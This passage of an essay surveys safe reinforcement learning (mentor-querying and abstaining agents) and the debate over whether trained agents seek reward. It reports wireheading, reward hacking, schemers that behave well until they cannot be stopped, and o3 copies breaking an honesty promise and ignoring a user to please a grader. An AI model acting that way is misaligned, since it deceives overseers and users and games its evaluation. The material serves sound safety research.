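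Even a simple class can be hard to learn if an adversary picks each situation to confuse the learner, so the positive results also require that no situation be too likely in advance. This condition is unnecessary if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the most mistakes the best learner could make while learning the policy when corrected after every choice.

### The algorithm

Plaut and colleagues extended these results to MDPs in 2025. At each step, their algorithm works as follows:

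1. A default learner, which has learned from some of the mentor's earlier answers, proposes an action.
2. The agent searches its stored examples for a situation within a distance ε in which the mentor chose this same action.
3. If it finds one, it takes the proposed action.
4. Otherwise it asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action, and stores the situation and the answer.

The agent also asks the mentor at randomly chosen steps and uses the answers to train the default learner. In one version, this learner keeps a weight for every policy in a finite list that approximates the class. When the mentor answers, the learner cuts the weight of each policy that disagreed with the answer to about 37% of its value, then rescales all the weights. It proposes an action at random, with each action's probability proportional to the total weight of the policies that choose it.

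Suppose the learner proposes the stairs for a 4-kilogram parcel, and ε is 0.2 kilograms. If the mentor took the stairs with a 4.1-kilogram parcel, the robot takes the stairs. If the only stored parcel near 4 kilograms went by lift, the robot asks, because that example doesn't show that the stairs are safe. The robot also asks if it has no stored parcel near 4 kilograms.

### From few mistakes to low regret

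The proof has three steps, which Plaut and colleagues call reductions because each uses a solution to one problem to solve a harder one. The figures below ignore constants and assume that *T* is 100 million, one number describes the situation (*n* = 1), *L* is 1, and the best learner makes at most one mistake if somebody corrects it after every choice.

The first reduction, in which a mistake can't do lasting damage, limits how often the default learner gets an answer. If it gets answers at only *k* random steps out of *T*, the bound on its expected mistakes grows by a factor of *T*/*k*. When *T* is 100 million and *k* is 1 million, the learner makes at most 100 mistakes on average.

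The second reduction adds the search for similar examples to handle catastrophic risks. A mistaken action passes the check only if the mentor chose the same action in an example within distance ε. By local generalization, such an action adds at most *L*ε to the risk. The algorithm sets ε to 1 in 10,000, so 100 mistakes add at most 1% to the total risk. For two actions, this check requires perhaps 20,000 more questions, few compared with the million used for training. As *T* grows, the bound on the total added risk goes to zero.

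The third reduction applies the same algorithm to an MDP with traps, where local generalization now concerns next-state probabilities. Suppose the agent and the mentor control identical robots that start in identical buildings. The robots end up in different states only if one of the agent's mistakes changes where its robot goes next. The probability of this is at most 1% over the whole run, by the same calculation. Even if the agent's robot then earns nothing for all 100 million steps, its expected loss from ending up in worse states is at most 1 million. Mistakes can also lose at most 100 in total immediate reward, so average regret is at most about 0.01 per step.

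The total added risk has to go to zero because this last calculation multiplies it by *T*. Similarly, a hint about the two doors has to be more reliable when the lifetime is longer.

Both regret and the expected number of questions therefore grow more slowly than *T*, which answers an open question from the 2024 paper. Plaut and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no earlier work implies such a result for an unknown environment with infinitely many states, irreversible errors and no resets. They know of only two other papers that use outside help to bound regret in MDPs with irreversible errors and no resets, by Kosoy and by Maillard and colleagues (2019), and both assume finitely many states. Under that assumption an agent could eventually ask about every state, but in the real world it may never meet exactly the same situation twice.

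### The price of detailed descriptions

The bounds on regret and on the number of questions both grow as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

apart from constants and, for regret, logarithmic factors. The share of steps on which the agent asks therefore shrinks as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, which is very slow if *n* is large:

| Numbers describing a situation | 1 million steps | 100 million steps | 1 trillion steps |
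|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 10% | 4.6% | 1% |
| 5 | 32% | 22% | 10% |
| 10 | 53% | 43% | 28% |

With ten numbers, the share falls to 1% only after 10⁴⁴ steps. The bound on average regret shrinks equally slowly. These are upper bounds, so an agent might ask less often in practice, but they don't guarantee that an agent that relies on a camera will become usefully independent of its mentor.

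The dimension matters because the mentor's answers have to cover the space of situations. To have an example within about 0.1 of every point, the agent needs roughly 10 examples on a line and 10 billion in ten dimensions. Plaut and colleagues suggest using data from before deployment, which could supply many of these examples. The 2025 algorithm already asks less often than the 2024 one, which over 100 million steps would ask on 4.6% of them if one number described each situation and on 64% if ten did.

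This slow rate isn't specific to safe learning. Plaut and colleagues point out that a 2012 regret bound by Ortner and Ryabko has exactly the same exponent for infinite-state MDPs in which the agent can recover from every error.

### What the mentor and the agent must be able to do

The guarantee protects people only if the mentor is safe. If the mentor causes a catastrophe once in a million steps on average, the probability of at least one over a million steps is about 63%, and an agent with zero regret runs the same risk. Plaut and colleagues recommend a mentor who is almost always safe over the whole run, and suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

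The mentor must also be available whenever the agent asks, and must answer before the agent acts. If each answer takes ten seconds, a million answers take about 2,800 hours, which a small team could manage. If the agent asks on 43% of 100 million steps, the answers take about 120,000 hours. A surgical robot can sometimes pause for an answer, but a car about to hit something doesn't have time to wait for one.

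A language model could answer faster than a person, at a price per question. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a rule for deciding when to buy such advice. The agent estimates the benefit of asking, subtracts a margin for error, and asks only if the result is at least the price. For example, if the estimated benefit is 5, the margin is 2, and the price is 4, the agent doesn't ask, because the benefit might be only 3. Any net gain it misses by not asking is less than twice the margin.

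Under this rule, the agent asks less when it is more uncertain about the benefit, whereas Plaut and colleagues' agent asks because a situation is unfamiliar. The rule makes sense when the main concern is wasting money on advice, but it could be dangerous near a trap. The rule's guarantee also applies to each decision separately and doesn't bound regret over a whole run. An early question might improve later learning, or use up a call that would have been more valuable later.

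Reliably recognizing unfamiliar situations may be the hardest requirement to meet. The algorithm needs exact distances between situations, under a description for which local generalization holds. If the robot's description of the stairs leaves out whether they are wet, a wet staircase looks identical to the dry one that the mentor climbed yesterday, so the robot climbs without asking. Plaut and colleagues compare the requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and building one remains a major open problem.

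They give an example from medicine in which the right description is hard to find. A 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray and a 3.1-millimetre spot normally carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, a description that recorded only size would violate local generalization, and a suitable description would have to place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know *L*, but a large *L* weakens the guarantee. If *L* is 1,000 instead of 1, the bound on the added risk in the example above is 10 instead of 0.01, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Reducing the bound to 0.01 again would take 10²⁰ steps.

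The agent may also do no better than its mentor. If the mentor always takes the lift, an agent that always takes the lift has zero regret, even if the stairs are much better. Since the algorithm doesn't use observed rewards, it can't discover that the mentor's choice is poor. Kosoy's agent can approach optimal reward if the mentor sometimes takes the best action, and Mentee can combine what it learns into a better policy. But Kosoy's proof requires a short enough list of possible environments, and Mentee's guarantee excludes the loss from a fall it has already suffered.

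### Abstaining when nobody can help

Giving every AI system a human supervisor may become impractical as companies deploy more of them. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) therefore studies an agent that has no mentor but can abstain. At each step, the agent receives an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits, which means following a policy it learned earlier. The reward for committing is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative.

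The agent knows that the policy earns a positive reward on one familiar input. Distance from that input measures unfamiliarity, and the reward for committing can change by at most *L* per unit of distance. A robot whose policy was trained on dry stairs might commit when the stairs are nearly dry but leave the parcel at the entrance when they are flooded.

Bandit algorithms commonly begin by trying every action once, which can be disastrous here. Liaw and Plaut show that if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough that their average distance is infinite, then for some reward functions, committing on the first step regardless of the input has an infinite expected loss.

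Caution doesn't solve the problem if every input is extremely unfamiliar. Suppose all the inputs in a run of *T* steps lie at distance *T*. Committing might always earn 1, in which case an agent that never commits gives up a reward of *T*. But committing even once might instead lose about *LT*. No algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret, for much the same reason as in the two-door problem.

The algorithm explores only within a distance of ln *T* from the familiar input, which is about 18 for 100 million steps, and always abstains beyond that. It divides this region into small cubes and keeps a separate average reward for each. Inside a cube, it commits until even its most favourable estimate of the average reward is negative, then abstains there permanently. With *L* = 1, one commitment inside the region can lose at most about 18, which the agent can make up for over a long run.

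For independent inputs from a fixed distribution, the expected regret is at most of order

$$T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1} + T \Pr\left(\lVert x \rVert \ge \ln T\right)$$

if *L* and the noise in the rewards are fixed. The second term is the cost of abstaining on inputs *x* outside the region. Both terms grow more slowly than *T*, but the bound says little at realistic lengths. With *n* = 1 and 100 million steps, the first term is already about 73% of *T*. The cost of abstaining can also fall very slowly. If the share of inputs beyond distance *r* is 1/*r*, the agent abstains on about 5.4% of them in a run of 100 million steps, and still on 2.7% in a run of 10¹⁶.

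The model contains no traps, since the agent's choices don't affect which inputs come next. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that any particular loss becomes acceptable if the run is long enough, and they suggest studying inescapable states in later work. The agent must also be able to abstain safely at every step. A robot can safely leave a parcel at the entrance, but if it stops halfway up the stairs, it may fall or block somebody's way out.

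## Whether convergence theorems predict that trained agents seek reward

An agent that abstains or asks for help deliberately leaves some actions untried, and one of these might be seizing control of its own reward. Suppose the delivery robot gets a reward of 1 whenever a computer in the post room logs a delivery. If the robot can reach the keyboard, it could log deliveries all day without carrying anything. AI safety researchers call this wireheading. The convergence theorems are relevant to whether training produces agents that do this, because staying at the keyboard is the policy that earns the most reward.

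### Turner's argument

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reinforcement learning does not produce reward-seeking by default. It defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. A robot that logs false deliveries fits this definition, but one that keeps carrying parcels while the computer that gives the reward is switched off does not.

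Turner illustrates the theorems with value iteration, which repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to a table of values until they stop changing. A large reward in one state raises the values of neighbouring states, then of their neighbours. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1,000 that lies 50 steps away is worth about 5.2, compared with 0.59 for a delivery by lift, so the optimal policy is to seek the larger reward. Turner writes that if people learned this way, they would have to cross the world to take a sufficiently rewarding drug.

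His argument that this doesn't happen has four steps:

1. The theorems guarantee an optimal policy only under certain conditions, including exhaustive exploration.
2. An agent in the real world that tried every action would soon destroy itself, so capable agents won't explore like that.
3. They therefore need not try wireheading either.
4. The theorems therefore don't apply to them, "even in spirit".

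In September 2023, Turner added a note that the post concerns model-free policy gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE. Model-free methods adjust an agent's behaviour without building an explicit model of what its actions lead to.

### Testing the steps

The first step is right about Q-learning, which is guaranteed to converge only if it visits every state-action pair infinitely often. Value iteration, however, doesn't explore. The designer supplies the transition probabilities and rewards, and the algorithm calculates the best policy from them. So in Turner's example, the distant reward changes the agent's plans before the agent has been near it. A robot with a good model of its building could likewise work out that typing entries produces reward, without having typed one. The restriction to model-free methods excludes algorithms that plan in this way, but a network trained by a model-free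 algorithm may still learn to predict consequences.

For REINFORCE with a tabular policy and regular resets, the convergence proof establishes that the agent explores exhaustively rather than assuming it. But the proof doesn't bound how long this takes, so Turner's conclusion about real training still holds, though here because exploration can be too slow rather than because it is dangerous.

The second step describes a single agent with a single life, but developers often train many copies in simulators and reset each one after an accident. If an action has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in an episode, it has a more than 99.99% chance of occurring at least once in ten million episodes. A fatal fall ends one copy's episode, while a successful attempt at wireheading can change the policy that all the copies share. Even many copies are unlikely to try an action that the policy almost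 never produces. If the chance per episode is one in 10¹⁵, the chance that the action occurs in ten million episodes is only one in 100 million.

The third step doesn't follow from the second. A robot may avoid the shaft because a fall would destroy it, but typing an entry on the keyboard takes one action and is unlikely to damage the robot, so even a cautious agent might try it. Turner considers an agent that hits its reward button by chance early in training, and he advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee the effects of pressing it. This advice would be unnecessary if limited exploration were enough to keep the agent away from the button.

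Readers of the post also replied that an agent can discover that reward and task can differ without trying anything unusual. If the computer logs a delivery when the robot reaches the right door, whether or not anybody receives the parcel, the robot will sometimes earn a reward for an incomplete delivery during ordinary work. Training will then favour leaving parcels on the floor if that is quicker.

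Turner answered his critics with the example of an agent that deliberately avoids a reward. Training has taught it to collect raspberries, each worth a reward of 1, and it now faces a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. The agent foresees that getting the blueberry would lead it to seek blueberries and collect fewer raspberries, so it stays out of the maze and is never trained on the data that would change it. One reader objected that an agent able to foresee this change could also foresee the larger reward, and that existing model-based algorithms would go for the blueberry. The outcome depends on whether the agent plans to maximise predicted reward or something else it has learned to value, which is the point in dispute.

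Other readers suggested that the theorems at least describe what happens if training runs for long enough. Turner replied that this limit is not well defined for real training unless someone specifies which situations the infinite data contain, in what proportions, and whether the agent may interfere with its training. An agent that set its own learning rate to zero would violate the theorems' conditions however long it ran. This reply is convincing for an agent that acts for years in one world, but weaker for training on a fixed set of tasks with resets. There the developer controls the data and the learning rate, so the limit is well defined, even if no real run comes close to it.

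### What an inapplicable theorem leaves open

Turner's argument supports the view that the convergence theorems don't prove that trained agents will seek reward, but it doesn't establish that reward-seeking is unlikely. An agent can reach a high-reward policy without meeting the theorems' conditions, as the greedy backgammon program did. If violating the conditions were strong evidence against high-reward behaviour, it would also be evidence that PPO can't train useful agents.

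Even a theorem that did apply would not settle what an agent pursues. It would show that the agent takes the best actions in the states it visits during training, but a table listing the right action for each state could take those actions without representing reward. Training may never have included a case where the agent had to choose between the keyboard and an honest delivery, and then the theorem would not establish which one it would choose.

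Turner also thinks reward-seeking is unlikely because training strengthens the computations that led to a reward. When an agent is rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin, those computations probably concern rubbish and bins. He denies that selecting agents for high reward must produce agents that want reward, since evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue it. If an agent earns a reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, selecting for high reward selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. An agent that earns high reward in training could therefore have many different aims, but seeking reward is still one of them.

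The argument from existing computations is weaker for language models. In 2022, Turner acknowledged that he had not analysed how pretraining changes the starting point. He has since accepted that language models already have a concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen reasoning about reward from the start. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, but still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

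### An agent that treats reward as evidence

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, reached the opposite conclusion to Turner's for an idealised agent that must learn its goal. Suppose the robot is unsure whether its goal is for parcels to arrive or for the computer to log deliveries. As long as every log entry is accurate, both hypotheses predict the same rewards, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. Cohen and colleagues argue that such an agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied its designers, and that no observation can refute this. The agent then has an incentive to intervene in how it gets its reward.

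The robot doesn't need exhaustive exploration to reach this point. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step and γ is 0.9, with values scaled so that earning *r* forever is worth *r*. A false entry earns 1 per step if the log is what counts and nothing if the parcels are. If the robot gives the log hypothesis a probability of *q*, tries one false entry, and returns to honest work if it fails, its plan is worth

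$$q \times 1 + (1-q) \times 0.9 \times 0.6$$

This exceeds 0.6 if *q* is more than about 13%. The robot then tries the keyboard once, finds that it gives reward, and keeps using it. If its owners would notice the false entry and switch the robot off, it would lose much more reward by trying the keyboard, so it would do so only if *q* were higher.

Cohen and colleagues assume that the agent plans towards a learned goal in an unknown environment. In the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen counts six assumptions in their paper and states a much stronger conclusion, that a sufficiently advanced agent planning over the long term would cause everyone to die. One assumption is that the agent can generate hypotheses at least as well as a human. A commenter on the essay grants this but replies that a monk can hypothesize that narcotics would feel more rewarding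 than meditation and still refuse them, because they would turn him away from what he values.

The monk already has aims that don't depend on the reward, whereas Cohen and colleagues' agent infers its aims from the rewards it receives. Turner accepts that AIXI, which maximises reward by definition, would wirehead, but he doubts that real reinforcement learning produces anything close to it. The main disagreement is therefore over whether a trained network treats reward as information about its goal. A model-free algorithm uses reward to adjust the network's weights, and we can't infer from this alone how the resulting network will reason.

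An agent might also take over its reward channel without valuing reward. Turner quotes the researcher Quintin Pope as saying that an AI would probably want to control the reward button so that nobody could use it to change the AI's values.

### Behaviour that fits several motives

Researchers have often caught language models "reward hacking", for example writing code that outputs the answers a test expects without solving the problem. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* separates two meanings. In one, training strengthens an undesired behaviour because the reward function scores it highly. In the other, a model cheats on a task given in its prompt. Neither requires the model to pursue reward for its own sake, and Turner argues that most observed cases are unintended solutions, not attempts to maximise the reward signal.

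The behavioral selection model, a framework published in December 2025, describes why the motive is hard to identify. It asks which patterns of reasoning cause themselves to survive training and so to influence the model's behaviour after release. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, lists three candidates:

- Fitness-seekers aim at being selected, or at something closely connected to it, such as reward.
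- Schemers aim at being selected because it gives them power to pursue some other long-term goal.
- Kludges are collections of narrower aims that happened to earn reward in training, such as passing tests or flattering the user.

All three would leave parcels on the floor if training rewarded it, but they could behave very differently after training. A fitness-seeking robot might go to the keyboard as soon as somebody left the post room unlocked, while a kludge might only keep leaving parcels on the floor. A schemer might deliver every parcel properly until its owners could no longer stop it. Catching a robot leaving parcels on the floor therefore doesn't show which kind it is. According to the follow-up post, the framework also leaves out how an AI's aims might change through reflection, which could turn out to be the dominant influence.

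### More varied tasks

A reason to expect reward-seeking is that it could work on every task, while most skills help with only a few. *Physics of RL* (March 2026) turns this idea into a simplified mathematical model. On each task *i*, the agent's expected reward is

$$J_i = p_i R_i + (1-p_i) L_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that an attempt involves reasoning about reward, $R_i$ is the average reward of such attempts, and $L_i$ is the average reward of all others. Reward-seeking has an advantage if $R_i$ is larger than $L_i$, but the model also lets both skills improve with practice.

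An ordinary policy gradient shows why the number of tasks matters. It raises the parameter behind $p_i$ at a rate proportional to $p_i(1-p_i)(R_i-L_i)$. If $p_i$ starts at 0.001 and the advantage $R_i-L_i$ is 0.2, this rate is only about 0.0002. Meanwhile, the agent practises its task-specific methods in 999 of every 1,000 attempts, so $L_i$ may catch up with $R_i$ before $p_i$ has risen noticeably. But if the agent trains on 1,000 such tasks, and any increase in reasoning about reward on one task carries over equally to all the others, the combined rate is about 0.2. If $p_i$ started at 0.0001, reaching that rate would take 10,000 tasks.

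In the simulations in *Physics of RL*, which used up to 10,000 tasks, reward-seeking likewise took more tasks to dominate when it was less likely at the start, and the relationship was close to a straight line on a log-log plot. These results assume that reasoning about reward gives better results on average at first and that it transfers between tasks at least as well as task-specific skills do. The post describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help an agent that reasons about reward. It involves no trained models. One commenter pointed out that general usefulness doesn't single out reward-seeking, since arithmetic is also useful across many tasks.

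Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes another simplified model, in which the solution an agent learns can depend on the strategies it happens to explore first. This fits Turner's view that an agent's training history shapes its aims, but this dependence on early exploration would favour reward-seeking if the agent already reasoned about reward when training began.

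### Changing what a model believes about its grader

An experimenter can distinguish an agent that pursues the task from one that pursues reward by changing what the agent believes about the reward and seeing whether its behaviour changes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) does this with language models from OpenAI. It defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what earns reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its answers.

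They had a language model write documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that described a fictional world. Each party's preference got about 4,600 documents, so a set with two opposed preferences had about 9,200. They then trained two copies of a model, each on its own set. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of programming and users preferred another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. The documents described only what each party preferred and not how AI models behaved, so that the models couldn't simply imitate them. If $R_1$ is the rate at which the first copy uses the first style, and $R_2$ is the rate for the second copy, the measure is

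$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive value means that the model tends to side with the grader.

The documents had to give two parties conflicting preferences because an earlier version of the experiment failed. It described only one party's preference, and models assumed that others shared it. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law favoured a certain style and concluded that the leadership must want it too. To test the improved method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

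They then applied it to copies of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader rose during training. Choices between the other parties changed comparatively little. In a further test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

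| Saved copy | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

By the measure above, Δ is about 0.75 for the early copy and 4.2 for the late one, so the change in belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early copy and about 68 in the late one. The late copy already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents. Its dishonesty therefore seems to have depended largely on what it expected the grader to reward.

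This bears on Turner's third step. The models learned about the grader's supposed preferences from text, and nobody rewarded them for acting on those preferences. A model can therefore act on a belief about reward that it has never tested, so limited exploration doesn't by itself prevent reward-seeking.

A second result connects reward-seeking with reward hacking. In gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with publicly available weights, the beliefs shifted behaviour towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average. In a version trained to cheat on tests, they shifted it by 86 points. The larger shift is hard to explain if the training taught only a few specific ways of cheating, but it doesn't show that every model that cheats has learned to care about its grader.

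The results for o3 come from a single training run, and the trend varied between tasks. Højmark and colleagues also can't rule out that an unnoticed difference between the documents favoured the grader. Their measure doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval from one that seeks approval to protect another aim.

A model that breaks a promise in order to complete a task is also not optimizing reward in Turner's sense, because it still completes the task. One of Højmark and colleagues' transcripts is closer to reward optimization. A user asked for an odd number, but information attached to the prompt showed that a grader rewarded even ones, and a late copy of o3 disregarded the user's request in order to satisfy the grader. The researchers selected this example, so it doesn't show how common such choices are. Repeating the test on newer models might not show this either,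 if the models recognise that they are being tested. In another selected transcript, gpt-5.5 treated a conflict between a grader and users as a test and wrote the code that users preferred.
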